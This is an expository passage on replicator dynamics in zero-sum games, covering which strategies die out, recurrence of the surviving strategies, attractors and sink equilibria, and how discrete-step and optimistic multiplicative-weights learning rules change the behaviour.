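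Strategy 4 can still do well for a while. If the shares are 10%, 10%, 70% and 10%, strategy 4 earns 1, the highest payoff. But the product x₁x₂x₃ is then 0.007, so strategy 4's share, integrated over all later time, is at most ½ ln[(1/27)/0.007], or about 0.83. A strategy that made up half the population would reach that total in less than two units of time.

Since no fully mixed equilibrium exists, Akin's theorem says that some mixture dominates another. Here are the payoffs of two such mixtures against each pure strategy:

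| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 of strategy 1, 1/6 of strategy 3 | −1/6 | −2/3 | 5/6 | 4/3 |
| Half of strategy 2, half of strategy 4 | −1/2 | −1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The first mixture earns exactly 1/3 more in every column. By the log-ratio argument, √(x₂x₄) tends to zero, so at any late time strategy 2 or strategy 4 must be rare. Dominance alone does not determine which one is rare, or whether they alternate. The equilibrium uses strategy 2 but not strategy 4, so strategy 4 is the one that vanishes.

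Together, the two results also give an exact formula. The log-ratio for the two mixtures changes at a constant rate, so if all four shares start equal,

x₄ = e^(−2t/3) · x₁^(5/3) · x₃^(1/3) / x₂

The product x₁x₂x₃ never falls below its starting value of 1/64, which keeps x₂ above 7%. Strategy 4's share is therefore at most about 4.8e^(−2t/3), which is below 1% from time 10 onwards.

### What dominance misses

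*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, November 2025) summarizes the theory differently. It states that if a two-player zero-sum game has no fully mixed equilibrium, "at least one strategy is dominated, and will be eliminated by the dynamic". It adds that the replicator equation eliminates dominated strategies iteratively and that the surviving strategies then keep circulating.

Some pure strategy vanishes in every such game, but it need not be dominated. In the four-strategy example, strategy 4 vanishes although no pure strategy is dominated. If "strategy" includes mixtures, the first half of the quotation is Akin's theorem, except that the dominance may be only weak. The second half then means only that a geometric mean tends to zero, and even that can fail when the dominance is weak.

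If one mixture strictly dominates another in a zero-sum game, at least one pure strategy in the dominated mixture dies out, though that strategy may not be dominated itself. Strict dominance drives the geometric mean of the shares in the dominated mixture to zero. Since each pure strategy in a zero-sum game either vanishes or stays above some positive share, the mean can tend to zero only if at least one of those strategies vanishes.

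Weak dominance can point to the wrong strategy altogether. In this game, strategy 1 beats strategy 3, strategy 3 beats strategy 2, and strategies 1 and 2 tie:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Strategy 1 weakly dominates strategy 2, but strategy 2 survives because the equilibria are the mixtures of the two that give strategy 1 at least half the weight. Strategy 3 vanishes, although it is the best reply to strategy 2. If xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, then x₁ grows at the relative rate x₃ and x₂ shrinks at the same rate, so the product x₁x₂ stays constant. Starting from equal shares, the population approaches about 87% strategy 1 and 13% strategy 2.

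This game also shows why the choice of equilibrium matters in the proof. The even mixture of strategies 1 and 2 has maximal support, but strategy 3 earns 0 against it, as do the other two. The divergence from this mixture depends only on x₁x₂ and so stays constant. Boone and Piliouras state that the divergence falls for any equilibrium of maximal support, but this is not always true when there are several. The divergence does fall for an equilibrium that satisfies strict complementarity, such as three quarters strategy 1 and one quarter strategy 2, so their conclusion about which strategies vanish still holds.

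Iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies never removes a strategy that survives under the dynamics. It leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, so no equilibrium uses a strategy it removes. But it may not remove every strategy that vanishes. If the remaining game has a fully mixed equilibrium, elimination leaves exactly the strategies that survive.

Boone and Piliouras give an example by adding a strategy called Fork to rock-paper-scissors. Fork loses 10 to each of the other three strategies, all of which strictly dominate it. Removing Fork leaves ordinary rock-paper-scissors, whose equilibrium uses all three strategies, so Fork is both the only strategy eliminated by dominance and the only one outside the equilibrium's support. Fork's share falls steadily from the start because it always earns less than the average.

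Elimination also finds every vanishing strategy in a one-population game with three strategies and no ties. Either the strategies beat each other in a circle and all three survive, or one beats both others. In the second case, the winner strictly dominates the strategy that loses to both others. Once that strategy is gone, the winner dominates the remaining one too. Without ties, an example like the one above therefore needs at least four strategies.

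### The sizes of the payoffs

Which strategies survive often depends on how much each win is worth, as well as on who beats whom. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (Geiger, Knebel and Frey, 2018) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors-lizard-spock, in which each of five strategies beats two others and loses to two. All five survive if every win is worth 1, but two can die out if some wins are worth more than others, even though each strategy still beats the same opponents.

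Changing a single payoff in rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock can make strategies vanish. Suppose paper's win over Spock is worth w and every other win is worth 1. If w is below 2, the game has a fully mixed equilibrium, so no strategy vanishes. If w is above 2, the only equilibrium plays rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. Against this mixture, lizard earns −1/3 and Spock earns (2 − w)/3, so both die out. When w is 3, each of the five strategies is still the only best reply to some mixture, so dominance doesn't explain why lizard and Spock vanish.

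In some games, which Geiger and colleagues call coexistence networks, all strategies survive regardless of the sizes of the wins. The simplest is rock-paper-scissors. Larger odd cycles, in which each strategy beats exactly one other and loses to exactly one, are also coexistence networks. Geiger and colleagues construct further examples with any odd number of strategies, but most games are not coexistence networks.

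Knebel and colleagues conclude that the number of surviving strategies in a single population is almost always odd. To coexist, the strategies must all earn 0 against some mixture of themselves. If their number is even, this is possible only when the entries of their antisymmetric payoff matrix satisfy a particular equation, which happens only by coincidence. With two strategies, for example, the two must tie. In large games where every pair of strategies has a randomly drawn winner and payoff, they find that about half of the strategies survive on average.

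Biggar and Shames give a two-player example in which a small change in one payoff changes the survivors. The row player earns the following, and the column player pays it:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 6 | z |
| b | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| c | 9 | 0 | 10 |

Column a is strictly dominated and always vanishes. If z is 3, row a also vanishes, leaving rows b and c against columns b and c. The summary is right in this case, because a mixture of 65% row b and 35% row c strictly dominates row a. If z is 5, row a survives and row b vanishes, even though iterated elimination removes only column a. Nothing dominates row b, because it is still the best reply to column b. Biggar and Shames make the change by raising z from 3 to 4, but row b vanishes only when z is above 4. At exactly 4, the three rows tie in equilibrium and all survive.

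### Starting close to the survivors

A strategy that eventually vanishes can start out very rare and still take over most of the population first. In the four-strategy game, suppose strategies 1 and 2 each start with a share of one in a billion, strategy 4 starts with one in a million, and everyone else plays strategy 3. Strategy 4 beats strategy 3 and grows at rate 2, while strategy 1 grows at rate 1 from a much smaller share. By time 9, strategy 4 makes up more than 98% of the population. Strategies 1 and 2 then spread at its expense, and in the long run it disappears.

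This is consistent with the bound on strategy 4's total share because that bound depends on the starting state. The product x₁x₂x₃ starts so small that the total can be as high as 19. More generally, Biggar and Shames note that every interior path converges to the surviving strategies, but not uniformly, so even a path that starts arbitrarily close to them may move far away first.

The set of states that use only the surviving strategies is therefore often not an attractor in the usual sense, which requires all nearby paths to stay near the set and approach it. Biggar and Shames prove that every zero-sum game has exactly one attractor that draws in all interior paths, and that this attractor depends only on which strategies do better than which others, not on how much better they do.

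For one population, one can find the attractor by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of each pair of strategies. The final group is the set of strategies that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. The attractor consists of all states that use only strategies in this group. In the four-strategy game, arrows lead from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, from 3 to both 1 and 4, and from 4 to both 1 and 2. Every strategy can reach every other, so the attractor is the entire state space, including states in which strategy 4 is common. In the two-player game with payoff z, the attractor is the same whether z is 3 or 5, although different rows survive.

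## How the surviving strategies keep circulating

If a zero-sum game has a fully mixed equilibrium, every strategy survives under the replicator equation, but play does not settle unless it starts at an equilibrium. Except for a set of starting points with zero volume, every path returns arbitrarily close to where it started, infinitely often. This property is called Poincaré recurrence, after Henri Poincaré, who proved the underlying theorem in 1890. To apply the theorem, one has to show that paths stay away from the boundary and that the motion preserves volume in suitable coordinates.

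### A constant divergence

Let c be a fully mixed equilibrium of a single-population zero-sum game. The divergence D of the state from c falls only while the population contains strategies that c does not use. Since c uses every strategy, D is constant.

It follows that the weighted geometric mean G(c) is also constant. None of its factors xᵢ^(cᵢ) exceeds 1, so each one must be at least as large as the whole product:

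xᵢ(t) ≥ G(c)^(1/cᵢ)

The right-hand side depends only on the starting state, so every share stays above a fixed positive level.

With two populations, each divergence can vary, but their sum is constant. In matching pennies, if p and q are the shares of the two populations that play heads, the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) never changes. So whenever one population moves towards an even split, the other moves away from it.

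### Volume in log-ratio coordinates

The suitable coordinates are the log-ratios zᵢ = ln(xᵢ/xₙ) for the first n − 1 strategies. They map the interior of the state space onto all of (n − 1)-dimensional space and send the boundary to infinity. By the quotient rule, zᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ − (Ax)ₙ.

Now imagine a cloud of starting states, each following its own path. Liouville's formula gives the rate at which the cloud's volume changes: it is the integral, over the cloud, of the sum of the derivatives ∂zᵢ′/∂zᵢ. Raising zᵢ alone raises xᵢ at the rate xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) and lowers every other share xₖ at the rate xᵢxₖ, so

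∂zᵢ′/∂zᵢ = xᵢ[aᵢᵢ − aₙᵢ − (Ax)ᵢ + (Ax)ₙ]

When one adds these terms up, the parts that involve strategy n cancel. What remains is the formula that Boone and Piliouras use:

expansion rate = Σ xᵢaᵢᵢ − x·Ax

The first term is the average payoff if everyone met only players using their own strategy, and the second is the actual average payoff. Both are zero for an antisymmetric matrix, so the cloud can change shape but its volume stays the same. In bad rock-paper-scissors, the average payoff is negative, so the volume grows and paths move outwards. If a win instead adds more to the payoff than a loss subtracts, the volume shrinks and paths converge to equal shares.

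With two populations, each log-ratio changes at a rate that depends only on the other population. Every derivative ∂zᵢ′/∂zᵢ is therefore zero, so the replicator equation preserves volume in every two-player game, zero-sum or not. But preserving volume isn't enough to guarantee recurrence. For example, if strategy 1 always beats strategy 2 by 1 in a single population, ln(x₁/x₂) rises at the constant rate 1. An interval of starting values keeps its length as it drifts to infinity, and strategy 2 dies out.

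Volume preservation does rule out attractors in the interior, because a cloud of states around an attractor would have to shrink.

### Why paths return

The states whose divergence from c is at most some fixed number form a set that no path enters or leaves, and this set has finite volume in log-ratio coordinates. For a small region U inside the set, let W be the part of U whose paths are outside U at times 1, 2, 3 and so on. The images of W at these times cannot overlap. If the images at times 3 and 5 shared a point, for example, then running the motion backwards from that point for 3 units of time would give a path from W that was back in W, and so in U, at time 2, which the definition of W rules out.

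All these images have the same volume as W. Infinitely many of them can fit into a finite volume without overlapping only if W has zero volume, so almost every path that starts in U returns to it. Repeating the argument for smaller regions and longer intervals between observations shows that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often.

Piliouras and Shamma had already proved this for two players, but Boone and Piliouras needed a separate proof for a single population. A single population behaves like two populations whose shares are always identical. But these states have zero volume in the two-population state space, so a theorem about almost every path might not apply to any path through them.

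The theorem does not specify how long a return takes. In *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared*, Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues (2020) note that the general upper bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the number of players. They simulated 64 players in a network of zero-sum games and used each player's strategy to set the color of one pixel in a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu. A rough likeness reappeared within several hundred iterations, but a clearer one took more than 100,000.

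Lechon-Alonso and colleagues point out that a recurrent population can't steadily improve by any continuous measure. If a continuous function of the population's state rose along a path and never fell again, the path could not return close to its start. This holds even though strategies with above-average payoffs become more common at every moment.

### Three, four and five strategies

In rock-paper-scissors, the constant divergence means that x₁x₂x₃ is constant. This also follows directly from the three growth rates, x₃ − x₂, x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₁, which add up to zero. If rock, paper and scissors start with shares of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, the product stays at 1/36, and each share swings between about 16% and 55%.

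The state space is a triangle, and the states with a given product form a closed curve around its center. The center is the only interior state at rest, so a path cannot stop on the curve and has to go all the way round. One circuit takes about 10.9 units of time near the center and much longer near the boundary, because the population lingers near each corner. In a simulation by Boone and Piliouras, a small square of starting states winds into a long spiral by time 225 because the states go round at different speeds, but its area in log-ratio coordinates does not change.

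They prove that every three-strategy zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium has such exact cycles. Recurrence alone would not imply this, even in a plane. In their counterexample, points move in circles, but a few of the circles contain a point at rest. Almost every path still returns, but a path on one of those few circles comes to a stop.

Four strategies give exact cycles too, for a less obvious reason. In this game, each strategy beats one neighbor, loses to the other, and ties with the strategy opposite:

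| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Strategies 1 and 3 have opposite growth rates, and so do strategies 2 and 4, so x₁x₃ and x₂x₄ are both constant. The state space has three dimensions, so these two constants confine each path to a closed curve. The second constant exists because the divergence from every fully mixed equilibrium is constant and the game has a line of equilibria, namely all states with x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄. An antisymmetric matrix with an even number of rows always has such a line if it has any fully mixed equilibrium. *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026) examines games with such a line and finds that the two equilibria where it meets the boundary are stable but do not attract nearby paths.

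With five strategies, play usually no longer repeats exactly. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock with every win worth 1, equal shares are the only equilibrium. Because the divergence stays constant, each path stays on a three-dimensional surface in the four-dimensional state space, but this doesn't force the path to repeat. Close to the equilibrium, the motion is approximately a combination of two oscillations, with periods of about 10.2 and 43.2. The ratio of the periods is 2 + √5, which is irrational, so the combination never repeats exactly. It nearly repeats after four of the slow swings, about 173 units of time, when the fast oscillation has completed 16.94 swings.

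Farther from the equilibrium, the two oscillations affect each other, and the motion can become chaotic. Boone and Piliouras cite numerical experiments in which Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found chaos even in small zero-sum games.

### Coupled oscillators

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain these differences by rewriting the game. In what they call a disc game, each strategy i is a point (uᵢ, vᵢ) in a plane and earns uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ against strategy j. Rock, paper and scissors become three points spaced evenly on a circle, and the four strategies in the table become the corners of a square. Other zero-sum games are sums of several disc games, each with its own plane. The number of planes is half the rank of the payoff matrix (the number of linearly independent rows). Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock needs two planes.

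With one plane, two numbers α and β describe the whole population at any later time:

xᵢ(t) = xᵢ(0) e^(αuᵢ + βvᵢ)

Both start at zero. If ū and v̄ are the population's average coordinates, strategy i earns uᵢv̄ − vᵢū, so the replicator equation becomes α′ = v̄ and β′ = −ū. Let P(α, β) be the sum of the expressions for the shares. Its derivatives with respect to α and β are ū and v̄, so

α′ = ∂P/∂β and β′ = −∂P/∂α

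These are Hamilton's equations from mechanics, with α as the position of an oscillator, β as its momentum and P as its energy. The energy is conserved because shares always add up to 1. Earlier work by Akin, Losert and Hofbauer put the replicator equation in Hamiltonian form, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the energy.

The function P is convex. If the strategies' points surround the origin of the plane, the curve P = 1 is closed and the population cycles around it exactly, however many strategies there are. Otherwise, the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, the curve extends to infinity, and some strategies vanish. The same geometric test works with several planes, each of which contributes one oscillator. The oscillators are coupled because each one's motion depends on the strategies' shares, which depend on all the oscillators. Close to an equilibrium the coupling becomes negligible,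 which is why two separate periods appear in the five-strategy example.

Lechon-Alonso and colleagues also apply this form to populations with a continuum of strategies. If the game is a sum of finitely many disc games, finitely many numbers still describe the motion exactly.

### Averages converge, though play does not

Let x̄ be the average state from time 0 to time T. In a single-population zero-sum game, ln xᵢ changes at the rate (Ax)ᵢ, so strategy i's payoff against the average state is

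(Ax̄)ᵢ = [ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)]/T ≤ −ln xᵢ(0)/T

The inequality holds because no share exceeds 1. As T grows, the right-hand side tends to zero for every strategy, so in the long run no strategy earns more than the game's value against the average state. The averages therefore approach the set of equilibria, and if there is only one equilibrium, they converge to it. This argument does not need a fully mixed equilibrium, so it also covers games in which some strategies vanish.

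In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy's share returns to its starting value after a complete cycle, so every strategy earns exactly zero against the cycle's average state. The shares must therefore average one third each, even on a cycle where each share swings between 16% and 55%.

The average payoff is a poor guide to the payoff at any particular moment. When the shares of rock, paper and scissors are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a newcomer who plays rock or scissors earns 1/6, and this opportunity returns in every cycle. But a newcomer who always played the same strategy would earn almost nothing on average in the long run. Starting from these shares, a newcomer who always plays rock can never earn more than ln 6, or about 1.8, in total.

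### When some strategies vanish

If the game has no fully mixed equilibrium, no interior path is recurrent. The replicator equation still preserves volume, but Poincaré's recurrence theorem does not apply because paths go to infinity in log-ratio coordinates as some strategies vanish. The divergence from a suitably chosen equilibrium falls as long as any strategy unused in that equilibrium is present, so a path cannot later come arbitrarily close to its starting point.

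The path's limit set contains only states in which the vanishing strategies are absent. The surviving strategies form a smaller zero-sum game that does have a fully mixed equilibrium, so almost every path that starts without the vanishing strategies is recurrent. An interior path gets closer and closer to states that these recurrent paths move through, but it never reaches them because each vanishing strategy keeps a positive share at every finite time.

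The shares of the surviving strategies may also stop changing. In a single population, if only one strategy survives, it takes over. If two survive, they must tie against each other, so any mixture of them is at rest. Circulation in a single population therefore requires at least three survivors.

If rock-paper-scissors has an added strategy, Fork, that loses 10 to each of the others, Fork almost disappears while the other three keep cycling. Fork's share, x₄, shrinks at the relative rate 10(1 − x₄), so the logarithm of x₄/(1 − x₄) falls at the constant rate 10. The share drops from 25% to about 0.2% in half a unit of time, while a small cycle of rock-paper-scissors takes about 10.9 units.

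Meeting a Fork player brings the other three strategies the same bonus, so it does not affect their shares relative to one another. Among the people who do not play Fork, the shares of rock, paper and scissors are x₁/(1 − x₄), x₂/(1 − x₄) and x₃/(1 − x₄). They follow the path of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, only more slowly while Fork is common. The product of these three shares is therefore constant:

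x₁x₂x₃/(1 − x₄)³

Boone and Piliouras compare two starting states. In one, all four shares are 1/4, so the constant is 1/27, its largest possible value. Rock, paper and scissors then remain equally common, and the population converges to the equilibrium (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0).

If the shares start at (3/16, 5/16, 1/4, 1/4), the shares among those who do not play Fork are 1/4, 5/12 and 1/3, and their product, which stays constant, is 5/144. As Fork disappears, the population approaches the cycle on which x₁x₂x₃ = 5/144, where each of the three shares swings between about 24% and 43%. The divergence from equilibrium falls from about 0.31 to about 0.02 but does not reach zero. A path converges to the equilibrium only if the first three shares start equal, so almost every interior path approaches a cycle instead.

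### Which games behave like zero-sum games

Some games follow the same replicator equation as a zero-sum game although their payoffs do not look zero-sum. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix has no effect on the shares, so every antisymmetric matrix with constants added to its columns gives recurrence whenever a fully mixed equilibrium exists. One can recognize such a matrix by checking that

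aᵢᵢ + aⱼⱼ = aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ

for every pair of strategies. Subtracting each diagonal entry from its whole column then leaves an antisymmetric matrix.

One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player gains 3. Two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. Both sides of the equation are 2, since 2 + 0 = 3 − 1. Under the replicator equation, this game is therefore equivalent to one in which defection beats cooperation by 1. The gains from mutual cooperation do not affect the dynamics, because everyone who meets a cooperator receives them. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 does not satisfy the equation, since 3 + 1 is not 5 + 0.

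Boone and Piliouras prove that no other single-population games with fixed payoffs preserve volume in log-ratio coordinates. The expansion rate is a polynomial in the shares, so if it is zero throughout any open region, it is zero everywhere. Its coefficients must then be zero, which gives the equation above.

This result requires fixed payoffs. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (Yin, Chen and Sinopoli, 2025) shows that one can write every polynomial replicator equation as a zero-sum game if payoffs may depend on the current shares. In one of its examples, strategy i earns xⱼ − xᵢ against strategy j, so the rarer strategy always wins. The payoff matrix is antisymmetric in every state, but the population converges to equal shares instead of circulating.

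### Networks and changing games

Recurrence extends to networks in which each player plays several games at once, one with each neighbor. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved this for networks of zero-sum games, and Boone and Piliouras allowed each node to be a population that also plays an antisymmetric game against itself. Skoulakis and colleagues only require that some set of positive weights, one for each player, makes the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs zero in every state, so the games between neighbors need not be zero-sum. If the network has a fully mixed equilibrium, the sum of the players' divergences with the same weights is constant, although each player's own divergence fluctuates. If that equilibrium is unique, time averages converge to it.

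These networks can also represent games whose payoffs change in response to play. Mai and colleagues (2018) modeled competing species in which each species does better when its own resource is plentiful, and the resources of common species become scarcer. Mai and colleagues proved recurrence with an argument specific to that model. Skoulakis and colleagues treat the environment as an additional player whose strategies are the resources. When species and resource match, the species gains μ and the environment loses 1. Weighting the environment's payoffs by μ makes the weighted sum zero, so the general theorem applies.

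In such a model, the equilibrium of the current game moves, so the divergence from it does not stay constant. There is a constant quantity only when the environment is treated as a player.

### What preferences determine

An attractor describes where all nearby paths end up, which can look very different from the recurrence of individual paths. In a single-population zero-sum game, the attractor depends only on which strategies beat which others. If we draw an arrow from each losing strategy to each strategy that beats it, no arrow leaves the final group, and the attractor consists of all states that use only strategies in that group. Biggar and Shames prove this by tracking h, the group's combined share of the population.

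Every strategy in the final group beats every strategy outside it, because an arrow or a tie in the other direction would lead out of the group. Payoffs between members of the group cancel. If the smallest win over an outsider is m, then

h′ ≥ m h(1 − h)

so the logarithm of h/(1 − h) rises at least at the rate m, and h tends to 1. In the game with Fork, the final group is rock, paper and scissors, and m is 10.

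If a fully mixed equilibrium exists, the final group must include every strategy. Otherwise h would rise at the equilibrium, which is impossible because nothing moves there. The attractor is then the entire state space. In rock-paper-scissors, it is the whole triangle, although each path stays on a single closed curve. Biggar and Shames relate this to chain recurrence, which allows arbitrarily small errors along the way. A series of these errors can carry a population from one curve to the next, and so from any state in the attractor to any other.

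For two players, the arrows run between pairs of strategies and show when one player can profit by switching. Researchers call a final group of these pairs a sink equilibrium. *What preferences can* (2026) explains that a random walk along the arrows ends up in such a group. In matching pennies, the four pairs form a single loop, so the whole game is one sink equilibrium. A coordination game has two, one for each outcome on which the players can agree.

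*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves Biggar and Shames's conjecture that, in every game, sink equilibria correspond exactly to attractors of the replicator equation. In its counterexamples, a sink equilibrium includes a pair of strategies that both players want to switch away from. Each arrow represents a switch by one player, but under the replicator equation both populations can shift at once. The path then leads to a mixture that gives weight to a pair outside the sink equilibrium, so the attractor must extend beyond the sink equilibrium. The paper combines several such games into a two-player game with two sink equilibria but only one attractor.

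In the simplest of these counterexamples, the problem arises in a two-by-two part of the game in which both players want to leave each of two opposite corners. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game. Let a be the row player's payoffs in the four corners, and suppose that both players want to leave the corners (1, 1) and (2, 2). The column player wants the row player's payoff to be low, so

a₂₁ > a₁₁ > a₁₂ > a₂₂ > a₂₁

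which is impossible.

Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a sufficient condition, pseudoconvexity, for the sink equilibria of a two-player game to determine its attractors. One can check it by examining the two-by-two parts of the game that overlap a sink equilibrium, and it holds in all zero-sum games. In general games, every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, so the number of attractors is finite.

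## What changes with discrete steps, noise and other learning rules

In a zero-sum game, the replicator equation eliminates every strategy that no equilibrium uses and keeps the others circulating. Elimination still occurs under most changes to the rule because it depends on a payoff disadvantage that accumulates. Recurrence is more fragile because it requires the divergence from equilibrium to stay exactly constant among the surviving strategies. Most changes to the rule make the divergence increase, which pushes play towards the boundary, or decrease, which makes play converge.

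### Fixed steps push play outwards

Exponential weights, the discrete-time counterpart of the replicator equation, eliminate strictly dominated strategies for every step size η. To see what happens to the rest, suppose that a two-player game has a fully mixed equilibrium, and let D again be the sum of the two players' divergences from it. One step changes D by

ln Σ xᵢe^(η(Ay)ᵢ) + ln Σ yⱼe^(−η(Aᵀx)ⱼ)

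The terms that involve the equilibrium cancel, because each player's equilibrium strategy earns the same against every opposing strategy. Since the exponential function is convex, the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average of the exponents. The first term is therefore at least ηx·Ay and the second at least −ηx·Ay, so D cannot fall, and it stays the same only at an equilibrium. For small η, D increases by about ½η² times the sum of two variances, one for each player's payoffs across their strategies.

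In matching pennies, let the row player win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ. With η = ½, four rounds look like this:

| Round | Row player's probability of heads | Column player's probability of heads | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 0.144 |
| 1 | 62% | 75% | 0.175 |
| 2 | 73% | 70% | 0.209 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 0.247 |
| 4 | 83% | 45% | 0.295 |

In the first round, the row player earns 0.5 from heads and −0.5 from tails, so she shifts towards heads. The column player earns 0 from either, so he doesn't change his strategy. In continuous time he would start shifting towards tails as soon as she moved, but here he reacts a round late, and this delay moves play away from the equilibrium.

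Close to the equilibrium, each round multiplies D by about 1 + η², so play spirals outward however small the steps are. A full circuit takes about 2π/η rounds, so D grows by about 87% per circuit if η is 0.1 and by 6.5% if η is 0.01.

*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that play moves away from a fully mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) independently proved convergence to the boundary for every constant step size. Bailey and Piliouras also show that if there is no fully mixed equilibrium, play approaches the states that use only equilibrium strategies, and among these it again moves away from equilibrium. Their results also cover gradient descent, networks of players and some decreasing step sizes.

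The players' average strategies, by contrast, form an approximate equilibrium in the long run. If all payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and both players start from even mixing, the standard regret bound implies that the two players together could eventually gain at most η per round by replying optimally to each other's averages. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* notes that this is what people usually mean by saying that such algorithms "converge" to equilibrium.

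Letting the players take turns removes the delay. In matching pennies, each turn then changes one player's log-ratio of heads to tails by an amount that depends only on the other player's current log-ratio. This moves points parallel to one axis and so preserves area exactly, whatever the step size. Boone and Piliouras report that this "leapfrog" method, which physicists use to simulate mechanical systems, gives recurrent discrete-time algorithms in zero-sum games.

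### Sensitivity to the starting point

When both players update at once, a small region of starting states does not keep its volume. In matching pennies, if p and q are the two probabilities of heads, each round multiplies area in log-ratio coordinates by exactly

1 + 16η²p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

This factor exceeds 1 in every interior state but approaches 1 near the boundary. *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019) proves a general version, which measures volume in the space of cumulative payoffs. Volume grows exponentially as long as every probability stays above some fixed level and η is small enough, except in trivial games where neither player's choice affects how the other's strategies compare. A region's diameter then grows exponentially too, so states that start close together move far apart. This is called Lyapunov chaos, and rounding errors in a simulation grow in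 the same way.

Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, derive two further results for small steps, under mild conditions on the game. First, if a set of starting states has positive volume, play from at least some of them eventually leaves any region that lies a positive distance from the boundary. Second, arbitrarily close to any interior state, there are starting states from which play reaches a point where each player puts almost all probability on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who start close to equal probabilities can therefore spend a long time playing almost only one move each, even though every move loses to another.

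The growth in volume is less informative about play near the boundary, where a large difference in cumulative payoffs may correspond to a tiny difference in probabilities. Cheung and Piliouras give examples in which volume expands but the mixed strategies are not unstable. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) extends the analysis to other two-player games.

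### Other regularized rules in continuous time

The replicator equation belongs to a large family of learning rules that preserve recurrence. Each player again keeps a running payoff total yᵢ for each strategy and chooses the mixed strategy x that maximizes

x·y − h(x)

where h, the regularizer, is a convex penalty that discourages extreme choices. If h is Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, this gives the replicator equation. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove recurrence in two-player zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium for every h that is continuous, strictly convex and sufficiently smooth. The players may even use different regularizers.

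The proof has the same two parts as before. First, volume is constant in the space of differences between running totals. Second, the sum over both players of h\*(y) − y·x\* is constant, where x\* is the player's equilibrium strategy and h\*(y) is the maximum she achieves in the formula above. For the replicator equation, this sum equals D up to a constant.

With h = ½Σ xᵢ², the two probabilities of heads in matching pennies move in exact circles around (½, ½), with a period of π, provided the circle fits inside the square of possible states. Larger paths run along the edges for part of the time, because this rule can reduce a probability to exactly zero.

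Under the related projection dynamic, which keeps no running totals, a slightly worse copy of scissors kept disappearing and returning. That cannot happen here, because a strategy's total continues to change while the strategy is unused. Once a strictly dominated strategy's total is at least 1 below the dominating strategy's total, the dominated strategy has probability zero, and it stays at zero because the gap keeps growing.

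In continuous time, a player who follows any of these rules has total regret of at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of h, which is ln n for the replicator equation with n strategies. Average regret therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, and the averages approach the set of equilibria. Piliouras, Rowland and colleagues (2021) strengthen this regret bound for the replicator equation in generic two-by-two games in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games*. In a zero-sum game, their result implies that a player earns at least the value of the game on average, even counting only the times when her mixed strategy was in a particular part of its range.

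### Optimistic updates

Optimistic exponential weights replace each strategy's latest payoff with twice that payoff minus the previous one. This amounts to forecasting that the last change in payoffs will repeat, which compensates for the delay that drives ordinary exponential weights outwards. From the same start in matching pennies, again with η = ½, D rises from 0.144 to 0.175 in the first round, when there is no earlier payoff to compare with. It then falls to 0.166, 0.142 and 0.109 over the next three rounds.

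To leading order in η, the forecast lowers D by η² times the sum of the two variances. The ordinary update raises it by half as much, leaving a net fall of ½η² times the sum. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, prove that for small enough steps, D falls each round by between η²/20 and 5η²/4 times this sum.

Strictly dominated strategies still vanish. The rule counts the latest payoff twice and every earlier payoff once, so a constant disadvantage keeps adding up.

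Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, first proved that play itself converges under this rule, assuming a unique equilibrium. Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, removed that assumption. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, play converges to an equilibrium from every interior start for any constant step size below 1/3. The proof was difficult because exponential weights also slow down near the boundary, so slow movement alone does not show that play is close to an equilibrium.

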